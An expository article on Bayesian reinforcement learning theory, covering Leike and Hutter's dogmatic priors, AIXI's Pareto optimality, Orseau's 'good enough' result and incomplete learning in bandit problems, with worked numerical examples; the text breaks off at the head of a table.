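# Dogmatic priors and Pareto optimality in Bayesian reinforcement learning

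## How a Bayesian agent learns and acts

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A Bayesian agent starts with a set of environments it might be in and a prior, which gives each environment a weight. It updates the weights by conditional probability as it observes more, and at every step it takes the action with the highest expected reward under the current weights. The prior determines the agent's initial beliefs and also influences what it later observes, because an agent that expects nothing good from an action may never take it.

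In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent's prior can almost completely determine how it behaves. They constructed what they called dogmatic priors, which give every computable environment a nonzero probability but still make the agent follow almost any chosen behaviour. They also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Earlier work had counted Pareto optimality among the merits of AIXI, the best-known ideal Bayesian agent.

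### Histories, policies and value

At each time step t, an agent chooses an action aₜ, and then its environment returns an observation oₜ and a numerical reward rₜ. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), a doctoral thesis that extends the 2015 paper, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal. The history h is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far.

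A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of actions, after every possible history. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given the history and the latest action. This setting lacks two assumptions made in much of the practical literature: that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, and that the agent can always return to an earlier situation. A mistake at step 3 may therefore still lower the rewards at step 3,000,000, and an environment may contain traps, which are low-reward parts that the agent can enter but not leave.

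Two modest assumptions do hold. The agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, so the agent discounts: later rewards count for less. Under geometric discounting, the most common kind, each step counts γ times as much as the step before, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the discounted sum from time t as

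(1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

where the factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π in an environment ν after history h, written V(π, ν, h), is the expectation of this sum when the agent follows π in ν from then on. A policy that earns reward 1 at every step has value 1.

The effective horizon is the number of future steps that account for all but a small share of the discounted reward. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 steps account for 99% of it; with γ = 0.9, the next 44 do. Geometric discounting keeps this number the same for the agent's whole life, but under other schemes it changes. For example, if the reward at step t has weight 1/t², the 99% horizon is about 99t steps, so the agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages. The length of the horizon affects whether the agent can recover the reward it gives up to run an experiment.

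A policy is optimal in ν if no other policy has a higher value there after any history. If the agent knew the true environment, conventionally called μ, it would only have to plan. It also has to learn because it does not know μ.

### One update and one choice

The Bayesian agent's answer is to average. It has an environment class, a finite or countable set of environments it considers possible, and a prior w that gives each environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν), with the weights summing to 1. Its predictions come from the mixture

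ξ = Σ w(ν) ν

which is the prior-weighted average of all the environments. After history h each weight changes to its posterior value,

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

where ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the observations and rewards in h, given the actions the agent took. An environment gains weight when it made the actual record more likely than the average environment did. If it gave the record probability 0, it drops out for good. The value of a policy in the mixture is the average of its values in the single environments, with posterior weights, and a Bayes-optimal policy is one whose value in the mixture is the highest.

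This example has two environments, A and B, and two actions, left and right. Each action yields a reward of 1 or 0, and the table gives the probability of a 1.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Environment B | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The agent gives A and B a weight of 0.5 each. In the mixture, going left yields a reward with probability 0.6 and going right with probability 0.55. An agent that acts only once should go left.

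Suppose instead that the agent has two steps, which count equally, and that it goes right first and gets reward 0. That outcome had probability 0.8 in environment A and 0.1 in B, so its probability under the mixture was 0.45. The posterior weight of A is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.45, or about 0.89, and the weight of B is about 0.11. Going left now gives reward 1 with probability 0.76, and going right does so with probability 0.28, so the agent switches to left. If the first reward had been 1, the weight of B would have risen to 0.82, and the agent would have gone right again, with a 0.77 probability of reward 1.

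Averaged over both outcomes, the expected reward from starting with right is 0.55 on the first step and 0.765 on the second, a value of about 0.66. Starting with left gives 0.6 and then 0.69, a value of about 0.65. So the two-step agent should start with right, even though left has the higher expected reward on the first step. Right separates A from B more sharply than left does, and that information raises the expected reward on the second step by more than choosing right lowers it on the first.

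A Bayes-optimal agent explores without an added curiosity bonus, whenever its beliefs imply that exploring will increase its expected total reward. When this leads to poor behavior, the cause is those beliefs.

### Universal priors and AIXI

An agent meant for any world needs a very large class of environments. The usual choice is every environment that a computer program can describe, with more weight on the simpler ones. To measure simplicity, one fixes a universal Turing machine to serve as the programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on that machine, and the standard prior gives ν a weight proportional to 2 to the power −K(ν). Ten extra bits of program make an environment about a thousand times less likely at the outset. Ray Solomonoff proposed this scheme in 1964 for predicting sequences. More generally, a universal prior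 is any prior that gives positive weight to every environment in this class.

Strictly, the class contains every *lower semicomputable* environment. For each one, some program prints better and better lower estimates of the probabilities, without showing how far they still have to rise. This looser condition is needed because a program may run forever without producing the next observation, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) explains that no algorithm can identify all such programs in advance. The class therefore has to include semimeasures, which are probabilities that may sum to less than 1. If an environment gives one possible observation probability 0.5 and the only other one 0.3, the missing 0.2 is the probability that no observation comes.

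The missing probability can be read as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies. Leike and Hutter treat semimeasures as mainly a technical device and note that their argument does not depend on this reading. Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to read the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next, which leads to other ways of calculating value. Under the standard definition, though, it affects value exactly as death would, because no further reward arrives. In one of their examples, with rewards halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale, a safe action gives reward 1/2, and a perilous action gives reward 1 but has probability 1/2 each time of ending everything before the reward comes. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always taking the safe action has value 1/2 and always taking the perilous one has value 1/3. When rewards are 0 or more, ending can never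 be better than going on, but an agent whose rewards are all negative would have reason to seek an ending.

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent for a universal prior. No computer can run it exactly, and theorists use it as an ideal for evaluating computable agents. The name covers many agents, because each universal machine gives a different prior and because an agent can choose any action that ties for the highest value.

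AIXI's class includes some environments with very short programs and extreme values. Whatever the agent does, the reward is 0 forever in a situation called hell and 1 forever in one called heaven. A program can also make entry to either depend on a single action. Every universal prior gives such environments some weight, and that weight need not be small.

### Why the choice of machine hardly matters for prediction

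A program that is short in one language may be long in another, so K and the prior depend on the universal machine. The *invariance theorem* limits the damage. For any two universal machines U and U′ of the usual kind there is a constant c such that

|K_U(ν) − K_U′(ν)| ≤ c for every ν.

This holds because one can write a single interpreter for U′ that runs on U, and put it in front of any program for U′. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as the two machines, in which case c is at most the length of the longer of the two interpreters, one for each direction. Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found the theorem independently in the 1960s. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov remarked that he expected reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands.

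A hundred bits still change a prior weight by a factor of 2^100, but the effect on prediction is much smaller because the bound on total error grows only with the logarithm of the inverse weight. The mixture always gives a sequence at least w(μ) times the probability that the true source μ gives it, so its forecasts cannot stay much worse than the true ones for long. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, state the classical bound that the squared errors of the mixture's predictions, summed over all time, are at most a constant times log(1/w(μ)), which for the universal prior is a constant times K(μ). When a program of p bits generates the sequence deterministically, Leike shows that the number of wrong predictions is at most about 1.4p. A 100-bit interpreter thus adds at most about 140 errors over an infinite run.

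The choice of machine is nearly harmless because its influence fades as the data grow, but over a short sequence it can determine the prediction completely. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that for any short beginning and any continuation, one can pick a machine that predicts exactly that continuation. The bound also applies only to the exact mixture. Li and Teng prove that for a predictor that approximates the mixture, the error in a single environment can grow in proportion to 1/w(μ) rather than its logarithm.

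A predictor with a poor prior recovers because, whatever it predicts, it keeps receiving data that correct its wrong forecasts. But an agent's data depend on its actions, so it may never see the data that would correct a poor prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

### What the agent learns about its own policy

One guarantee does carry over from prediction to action. Theorists call it on-policy value convergence, and in the form that Leike proves, it covers every environment μ in the class and every policy π. If the agent follows π in μ, then

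V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

as the history h grows, with probability 1. In words, the agent's estimate of how well its own policy will do from here on approaches the truth.

The proof has two steps. First, because μ has positive prior weight, the mixture gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ. A theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that the agent's forecasts of the entire future, not just the next step, converge to the true ones. Second, a value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so two forecasts that nearly agree on the probability of every event give nearly the same value.

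All of this applies only to the policy the agent actually follows. Suppose that going left always pays 0.6, and that the first move to the right leads to heaven in one environment and to hell in the other. The agent gives each environment a weight of 0.5. In the mixture, going right has value 0.5 and going left forever has value 0.6, so the agent goes left. Going left produces the same observations and rewards in both environments, so the weights stay at 0.5 and the agent keeps going left. A longer horizon helped in the two-step example, but it does not help here because the only action that would distinguish the environments is irreversible.

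If heaven lies to the right, this agent gets 0.4 less value than it could for the rest of its life. It still predicts the value of its own policy correctly, expecting 0.6 and getting 0.6. Its only false estimate is for going right, which it values at 0.5 when the true value is 1. On-policy convergence does not rule out this error, because it covers only the policy the agent follows and the agent never goes right.

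The agent has made no error in its calculations and is Bayes-optimal by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines this for AIXI as meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, although others may do better in particular environments. This expected reward is an average over environments, weighted by the prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) therefore warns that with a badly chosen universal prior, AIXI may never come to act optimally in its actual environment.

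## How a dogmatic prior stops an agent from exploring

The agent in the last example would have accepted a reward much lower than 0.6 if its prior had given more weight to the hell environment. With a weight of 0.9 on hell and 0.1 on heaven, going right would have had value 0.1 in the mixture, and the agent would have gone left for any reward above 0.1.

Leike and Hutter turned this into a general method. For any universal prior and any computable policy π, they shift most of the prior's weight to environments where any departure from π leads to hell. They call the result the dogmatic prior because the prospect of hell makes AIXI follow π as if it were a "dogmatic ideology".

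### The theorem

A history is consistent with π if every action in it is the one that π prescribes. In the version that Leike proves in the thesis, π is any computable deterministic policy, ξ is the mixture for any universal prior, and ε is any number greater than 0. Then there is another universal prior, with mixture ξ′, such that after every history h that is consistent with π and for which

V(π, ξ, h) > ε

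the action π(h) is the only optimal action in ξ′.

Because π's action is the only optimal one, no rule for breaking ties could lead the agent away from π. The agent keeps following π as long as it expects more than ε from doing so. Whoever builds the prior chooses ε in advance and can make it as small as they like.

The theorem holds even if π is a bad policy, such as walking in circles or doing nothing. It also holds if hell exists only in the agent's prior and not in the true environment. Because ξ′ still comes from a universal prior, the agent that acts on it is still AIXI.

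### The proof

For every environment ν in the class, Leike defines a twin, ρ_ν. While the agent's actions agree with π, the twin gives every observation and reward the same probability as ν does. The twin returns a fixed observation and reward 0 for the first action that differs from π's and for every later action, even if the agent goes back to following π.

In the earlier example with environments A and B, let π be the policy of always going left. Each environment's twin rewards left with the same probability as the original, 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B, but in both twins the first move to the right ends all reward. An agent that only goes left can learn which of the two probabilities applies, but not whether it is in A or in A's twin.

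The twins must belong to the environment class. They do, because a program for ρ_ν can run the program for ν alongside a program for π and compare each action with the one π would take. Therefore π has to be computable. It also has to be deterministic, so that each history has a single correct action and any other action counts as a departure.

**Shifting the weight.** The new prior leaves each environment a share ε of its old weight and gives the remaining share, 1 − ε, to its twin. If several environments have the same twin, because they differ only in what happens off the policy, the twin collects from all of them. The weights still sum to 1. No environment drops to zero, since each keeps at least ε times its old weight, so the new prior is universal too. Its mixture is

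ξ′ = εξ + (1 − ε)ρ, where ρ = Σ w(ν) ρ_ν.

With ε = 0.1, an environment that had a weight of 0.5 keeps 0.05 and its twin receives 0.45.

**Following π leaves the balance unchanged.** For any history h that is consistent with π, each environment and its twin give h the same probability, so ξ(h) = ρ(h). The posterior weight of ρ is therefore

(1− ε) · ρ(h) / ξ′(h) = (1 − ε) · ξ(h) / (εξ(h) + (1 − ε)ξ(h)) = 1 − ε.

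This is the same weight it had at the start. The agent does learn. If left gives a reward 80% of the time, weight moves from B to A and, in the same proportion, from B's twin to A's twin. But no weight moves between the originals and the twins, so after a million steps on π, the agent considers departing from π as risky as it did at the start.

So ξ and ξ′ make identical predictions as long as the agent follows π, and checking those predictions alone would not distinguish the dogmatic prior from the original one.

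**Comparing the two actions.** Following π has the same value in ρ as in ξ, so its value in ξ′ is

V(π, ξ′, h) = εV(π, ξ, h) + (1 − ε)V(π, ρ, h) = V(π, ξ, h).

By assumption this is greater than ε. Now let β be any other action, and write V*(ξ, hβ) for the highest value that any policy can reach in ξ after history h and action β. In ρ, everything after β has value 0. The value of taking β in ξ′ is thus at most

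ε · V*(ξ, hβ) + (1 − ε) · 0 ≤ ε

because no value exceeds 1. So π's action is strictly better than β, which completes the proof.

Leike and Hutter's original 2015 proof is a little shorter because it uses one punishing environment instead of a twin for every environment. This environment copies the whole mixture ξ until the agent departs from π. It gets a weight of 1/2 and ξ gets a weight of ε/2. Once the agent has observed anything while following π, these weights become 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.91 and 0.09 for ε = 0.1. The shortcut works only if the mixture belongs to the environment class. The class of all lower semicomputable environments contains its own mixture, but most smaller classes do not. Leike's proof with separate twins does not need this condition.

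### A policy worth 0.3 against an action worth 1

Suppose π is the policy of always going left, which gives an average reward of 0.3 per step, while going right actually gives a reward of 1 at every step. Let ε = 0.1. To make it as hard as possible for the dogmatic prior to stop exploration, suppose also that the original prior puts almost all its weight on environments where going right gives a reward of 1.

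| | Weight | Value of staying left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original environments (ξ) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Their twins (ρ) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Dogmatic mixture (ξ′) | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With the original prior, the agent would move right on its first step. With the dogmatic one, it compares 0.3 with 0.1 at every step and always moves left, so it loses 0.7 in value for the rest of its life.

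One move to the right would show the agent whether its environment is a twin. Every twin assigns probability 0 to a nonzero reward after a departure, so a single reward of 1 would eliminate them all and leave the agent with exactly the beliefs it would have had under the original prior. The agent keeps its 0.9 weight on the twins only because it never makes the move. Given its beliefs, it is right not to, because moving right has a 0.9 probability of losing 0.3 and a 0.1 probability of gaining 0.7, an expected loss of 0.2.

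In a LessWrong discussion of the result, *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a commenter suggested a phase of pure learning, in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try various outputs until it has updated away from hell. This would work against the prior in the table. It would not work against every universal prior, because one can also build twins that allow any action for the first million steps and punish departures only after that. A learning phase of a million steps would produce no evidence against them. Forcing the agent's outputs is also dangerous if the environment has real traps.

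Another remedy is to change how the agent chooses its actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to the posterior weights and acts for a while as if that environment were the true one. With ε = 0.1, the agent would draw from the original mixture about once in ten tries, and it would eventually go right.

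### When the agent breaks out

The theorem's condition concerns the agent's estimate of π's value, V(π, ξ, h), rather than its true value. The agent can stop following π only after a history at which this estimate has fallen to ε or lower.

Falling that low is necessary for a departure but not sufficient. If the original mixture ξ values the best alternative at only 0.5, then with ε = 0.1 the departure is worth 0.05, and an agent that expects 0.08 from π still stays. Exactly stated, the agent leaves π when there is some other action β for which

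ε · V*(ξ, hβ) > V*(ξ′, hπ(h)).

The right-hand side is the value of taking π's action now and acting optimally afterwards, which may include leaving π later. If the two sides are equal, the agent may do either.

Whether the agent ever leaves π depends on how π performs in the true environment μ. The on-policy convergence described earlier draws the estimate V(π, ξ, h) towards the true value V(π, μ, h). If the true value always stays above ε by some fixed margin, then from some point on the estimate stays above ε too, and an agent that has not left π by then will follow it forever. The LessWrong discussion describes this condition loosely as a minimum nonzero average reward, which is enough to keep AIXI following a policy forever.

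If the true value of π drops below ε and stays there, the agent's estimate of it falls too, and the agent can leave π as soon as it sees something better. So a dogmatic prior cannot indefinitely hold an agent to a policy that earns almost no reward.

The lock-in is still at risk early on, when the agent knows little and a few low rewards can change its estimate a lot. Suppose that in the true environment, going left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 at each step and otherwise 0. The original mixture gives a weight of 0.5 to this environment and 0.5 to another in which that probability is only 0.05. At the start, the agent expects a reward of 0.175 from going left. If the first four rewards are all 0, the estimate falls to about 0.107. A fifth 0 lowers it to about 0.095, which is below ε = 0.1, so the theorem no longer applies. The probability of five zeros in a row at the start is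 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The agent might still go left a little longer, because doing so would tell it more about left and it can always go right later. But if the zeros continue and right has a high expected reward under ξ, the agent will eventually go right.

A smaller ε would have prevented this. The estimate in this example cannot fall below 0.05, so with ε = 0.04 no run of bad luck would let the agent escape. A universal class has no such lower limit, since it includes environments in which left never gives a reward, and a long enough run of zeros can push the estimate arbitrarily close to 0. When rewards are random, some chance of escape therefore remains for every ε. Still, the estimate is above 0 after every history and ends up close to the true value. If the true value stays bounded away from 0, the lowest estimate over the agent's lifetime is above 0 with probability 1, so for any given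 environment of this kind, the builder of the prior can make the chance of escape as small as desired by choosing a small enough ε.

### AIXI as an imitator

The theorem doesn't establish what happens after very bad rewards, but Leike and Hutter answer most of this question with a corollary. For every computable policy π and every ε > 0, there is a universal prior for which AIXI's value differs from π's by less than ε in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

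The proof starts with a number of steps k large enough that rewards after step k make up less than ε of the total discounted reward. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, k = 459 is enough. Since there are finitely many actions, observations and rewards, there are finitely many histories of up to k steps, and after each of them the mixture gives π a value above 0. Some positive number ε′ is therefore smaller than all of these values. A dogmatic prior built with ε′ in place of ε makes AIXI follow π for the first k steps, however bad the rewards are. Its later actions can change the total by less than ε.

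Both values in this corollary are measured from the first step, and the corollary places no restriction on what the agent does after step 459. The agent may then abandon π and behave quite differently for the next million steps, which have little effect on the two values but may be most of the agent's life. Guaranteeing longer imitation requires the main theorem and its condition that π continues to yield reward.

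If an agent has a finite lifetime, so that rewards after some step m do not count, a small enough ε′ covers every history it can have while rewards still matter. For every deterministic policy there is then a universal prior under which only that policy's actions are optimal for the agent's whole life, or as Leike and Hutter put it, "every policy is an AIXI". The policy need not be computable, because its actions in the first m steps fit into a finite table.

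Neither corollary depends on whether π is good or bad. The same construction would make AIXI follow an expert's chess program or a policy of pressing one button. It may also be useful for safety. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, give an agent a comparable fear of large losses so that it avoids untried actions.

### Failures on easy tasks

Even in ordinary environments, AIXI is not guaranteed to do well if we assume only that its prior is universal. Leike and Hutter found this for three standard kinds of task.

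The first example is predicting a sequence of bits, with reward 1 for each correct prediction and 0 for each wrong one. A policy π that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 on average. A dogmatic prior for π can keep AIXI at that rate, even though guessing at random would earn 1/2. The agent sees the whole sequence and learns, through its mixture, to forecast which of its predictions will be wrong, but it keeps making them because it expects hell if it corrects them.

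In a Markov decision process, where the next situation depends only on the current one and the latest action, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop of situations with a nonzero expected reward. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms with unknown payout rates, the prior can keep it on any arm that ever pays. If one arm pays 5% of the time and the other 95%, a prior with ε = 0.01 suffices to keep the agent on the worse arm, barring an unlucky early run of the kind described above. Pulling the better arm once would be safe, and any standard bandit algorithm would do so within the first few rounds. Those algorithms are designed on the assumption that the environment is a bandit, whereas AIXI's prior gives some probability to every computable environment, including those that behave like a bandit only until the agent pulls the second arm.

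### A test in a small maze

John Aslanides tested the effect in software. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), his master's thesis supervised by Leike and Hutter, describes a program that runs computable approximations of AIXI and related agents in a web browser. In the standard set-up, the agent moves through a maze on a 10-by-10 grid. One square holds a dispenser that gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step, and walking reduces the agent's reward by 1 per step. The agent plans six steps ahead by simulating about 600 possible futures for each decision, and a run typically lasts 200 steps.

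Aslanides gave the agent a dogmatic prior that assigned a high probability, though less than 1, to the squares next to its starting point being traps. Falling into a trap would give a reward of −5 per step forever, while waiting in the corner gave −1 per step. The maze contained no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the entire simulation and collected no positive reward.

The numbers fit the theorem reasonably well. On a scale where the trap's −5 becomes 0 and the dispenser's 100 becomes 1, waiting is worth 4/105, or about 0.04. The theorem's condition then holds if the agent weights the traps at more than about 96%. A somewhat lower weight may also be enough, because a dispenser several squares away adds little to the value of moving, and one beyond the six-step planning horizon adds nothing.

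A small class of mazes and a rough planner are enough to produce the effect, so it does not depend on infinite classes of programs or on an agent that no computer can run. Aslanides chose both the class and the prior to produce this result, so the experiment does not show how often an agent with an ordinary prior would get stuck in the same way.

### What the construction needs

**The environment class has to contain the twins.** Leike notes that the result extends beyond AIXI to Bayesian agents whose class includes environments with irreversible mistakes. Without such environments, the original construction fails. If the class contains only bandits, for example, pulling the second arm cannot affect the first arm's rewards, so no environment in the class can make a departure from the policy lower the available rewards forever.

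The punishment does not have to last forever. For an agent with a bounded effective horizon, a long enough period without reward is nearly as bad as hell. Suppose that γ = 0.9, which gives a 99% horizon of 44 steps, and that the twins give no reward for 44 steps after a departure and then a reward of 1 forever. When ε = 0.1, departing is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.11, so the agent would still follow a policy that yields 0.3. Leike points out that a dogmatic prior can therefore lock an agent into a policy even when its class consists only of finite Markov decision processes in which every situation remains reachable. The exception is an agent whose horizon keeps growing, since any fixed delay eventually becomes short relative to the horizon.

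**In sequence prediction, a dogmatic prior stops exploration only if the agent's horizon is longer than one step.** Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward, and say of such an agent that "no threat of hell can deter it". The twins punish the departing step itself, so the threat does apply to a one-step agent, but obeying is sometimes worth nothing to it. Take a deterministic sequence and a policy that gets every third bit right. The agent's mixture learns to predict when the policy will be wrong. At those steps, an agent with a horizon of one expects a reward of 0 from obeying, which is below any ε, so it loses nothing by trying the other bit. That bit is correct, and the reward of 1 rules out the twins.

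A more far-sighted agent also values future correct predictions. Once it has learned the pattern, the lowest value it ever assigns to this policy is γ²/(1 + γ + γ²). This is about 0.30 for γ = 0.9 and 0.14 for γ = 0.5, both high enough to keep the agent on the policy when ε = 0.1. For γ = 0.3 it is about 0.06, so the agent can leave the policy. Not all short-sighted agents can do so. On a bandit arm with an average reward of 0.3, the expected next reward alone exceeds ε, so even an agent that looks only one step ahead stays.

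The argument depends on being free to choose the prior's weights. Every universal prior already includes all the twins, because they are computable. But the standard prior favours short programs, and a twin's program has to contain π as well as the original environment, so a twin usually weighs less than its original. Reversing that order requires a universal machine on which the punishing twins have the shorter programs. Leike and Hutter prove that such machines exist, and they call these choices of machine "unlucky or adversarial". The theorem does not imply that a machine chosen without this purpose would behave the same way, although an agent with an ordinary prior can also stop exploring, for less contrived reasons.

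## Why agents with ordinary priors also stop exploring

One might reply to Leike and Hutter that nobody ends up with a dogmatic prior by accident, and that an agent with an untampered prior might still explore enough.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally, at least on average over time, in every computable environment. In *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, Laurent Orseau (2010) refuted this for AIXI and for any other Bayesian agent with a static prior, meaning a prior that the agent changes only by conditional probability. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) write in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* that the key idea of the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. They found this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploring and collecting reward in a principled way.

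### Orseau's theorem

Leike states the result as follows. Take any prior over a class that contains all computable environments, and any policy π that is Bayes-optimal for it. Then there are an environment ν in the class and a time t₀ such that, with probability 1, at every step from t₀ on,

V*(ν, h) − V(π, ν, h) = 1/2

where V* is again the highest value that any policy can reach. The agent loses half of the full range of value, and never gets it back.

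Here we start with any prior, however sensible, and then construct an environment to fit it, whereas a dogmatic prior is itself constructed to fit a policy chosen beforehand.

The proof starts with an environment μ that has two actions, staying and exploring. Staying gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Exploring sends the agent on an excursion during which the reward is 0 whatever it does, then returns it to where it started. An excursion that begins at step t lasts for the effective horizon, which is the number of steps that contain all but a fraction 1/t of the discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, that is 44 steps for an excursion starting at step 100, 66 at step 1,000 and 88 at step 10,000.

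The best policy in μ is to stay forever, which has value 1/2. An agent that starts an excursion at step t has value at most 1/t at that moment, because it can get further reward only beyond the horizon.

To see why the Bayes-optimal agent must stop exploring, suppose that it kept exploring in μ forever. By on-policy value convergence, its estimate of its own policy's value would then approach the true value. The true value is at most 1/t at the start of each excursion, so its estimates at those times would approach 0.

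But the estimate cannot sink that far. Since μ is deterministic, it gives probability 1 to the history that actually occurs, while the mixture gives that history at most 1. The posterior weight of μ is w(μ)/ξ(h), so it never falls below the prior weight w(μ). In μ, staying forever is worth 1/2, and in every other environment it is worth at least 0. Therefore

V*(ξ, h) ≥ w(μ | h) · 1/2 ≥ w(μ)/2.

After every history, a Bayes-optimal agent expects at least w(μ)/2 from its own policy. This bound is fixed and positive, so an estimate that sinks towards 0 would eventually fall below it, which is a contradiction. There is therefore a last excursion, after which the agent always stays.

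This argument doesn't give a useful bound on when the last excursion happens. If we ignore the remaining error in the agent's estimate, it rules out excursions only after about step 2,000 when w(μ) is 0.001, and only after about step 10^30 when w(μ) is 2^−100. The agent can stop much sooner. Suppose experience has raised the weight of μ to 0.9 by step 100. Staying is then worth at least 0.45. Exploring is worth at most 0.01 in μ and at most 1 in any other environment, so its value in the mixture is at most 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or about 0.11, and the agent stays.

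Let t₀ be a step by which the last excursion is over. The environment ν behaves exactly like μ before t₀. From t₀ on, exploring gives a reward of 1 at every step, with no excursion, and staying still gives a reward of 1/2.

If the agent breaks ties by a fixed rule, its history in μ is determined in advance, and its history in ν is the same. It reaches t₀ in ν with the same record as in μ, stays, and again receives 1/2, so it has no reason to choose differently at the next step. The best policy in ν has value 1, but the agent's policy has value 1/2.

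The environment ν is computable because a program for it needs only a program for μ and the number t₀. Even if t₀ can't be calculated from the prior, it is a fixed number that a program can contain. So the agent's prior gives ν a positive weight. While the agent stays, the ratio between the weights of μ and ν never changes, just as with an environment and its punishing twin.

### Good enough

Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. Leike explains that the agent eventually decides its current strategy is good enough and that it would lose more reward by exploring further than it can expect to gain. How much doubt the agent tolerates depends on how much reward is at risk. Late in its life, when an excursion would forfeit nearly all the reward it could otherwise get, an agent that considers only μ and ν explores if it thinks the probability that exploring now gives a reward of 1 is more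 than about one half. It may give this a 40% chance and still never check.

The proof covers every prior because the excursions keep getting longer. If exploring meant losing only one step's reward, an agent with γ = 0.9 that explored once and then went back to staying would have a value of 0.45 in μ, which does not conflict with the lower bound of w(μ)/2. Some Bayesian agents would then keep exploring forever. For example, an agent that expects frequent changes may find it worthwhile to give up one reward now and then to see whether anything has changed. As the excursions lengthen, the value lost by exploring approaches all the value the agent would get by staying, so the agent eventually stops exploring under any prior.

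A fair objection is that ν is also rigged, this time on the side of the environment. It changes without warning, right after the agent last explores, and the theorem does not show how often an agent would meet anything like it. The agent's behaviour is also sensible, because exploring often to guard against ν would lose it most of its reward in μ, where there is nothing to find. But an agent can also stop exploring too early without any rigging, in an environment that never changes. Economists had found examples of this long before anyone studied AIXI.

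### Incomplete learning in bandit problems

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* explains that such a monopolist's problem often has the structure of a two-armed bandit, with each price as an arm, so the best policy involves some experimenting. Rothschild found that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand, and may settle on the worse price and charge it forever.

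Later authors found the same thing in more general settings. Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, showed that under general conditions a discounting agent's beliefs converge, though not necessarily to the truth. Learning everything is optimal in only some of their cases. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof of incomplete learning for discounted bandits with any number of arms. "Endogenous" data depend on the learner's own choices. According to the survey *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), their proof generalises both Rothschild's result and a 1992 result by Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram, who had assumed priors with finitely many possibilities.

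*Asymptotic Randomised Control with applications to bandits* (2020) describes a simple case in which one arm's reward is fixed and known and the other's is unknown. Pulling the known arm doesn't change the agent's beliefs, so an agent whose choice depends only on its beliefs will never return to the unknown arm once it pulls the known one. The probability that the unknown arm is better may still be well above zero when this happens, and it won't change afterwards.

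### A safe arm and an unknown one

Suppose a safe arm pays 0.6 at every step. A second arm has a fixed payout rate, which is the probability that a pull pays 1 rather than 0. The agent does not know this rate and considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s successes and f failures, it assigns probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) to a success on the next pull. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

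At first the unknown arm has an expected reward of only 0.5, but trying it is still the better choice. The agent could pull it once, keep pulling it after a success, and return to the safe arm after a failure. After a success the expected rate is 2/3, so this simple plan has the value

0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.62

which is more than the 0.6 from the safe arm. The optimal plan is worth at least as much.

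Now suppose that the first pull fails. The expected rate drops to 1/3, and the agent has to decide whether a second pull is worthwhile. To find out, one can work backwards from what might follow it. Imagine that after the second pull someone told the agent the true payout rate for free, so that it could choose the better arm from then on. Averaged over the rates still possible, it would then earn 0.6512 per step if the second pull succeeded and 0.6064 if it failed. No actual plan can do better than one with free information, so the value of pulling again is at most

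0.1 × 0.333 + 0.9 × (0.333 × 0.6512 + 0.667 × 0.6064) ≈ 0.593.

This is less than 0.6, so the agent takes the safe arm. It learns nothing from that arm, so it keeps taking it forever. The same method shows what the agent does when the first pull succeeds and later ones fail.

| Results so far | Expected rate of the unknown arm | Probability that it beats 0.6 | Value of pulling it now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
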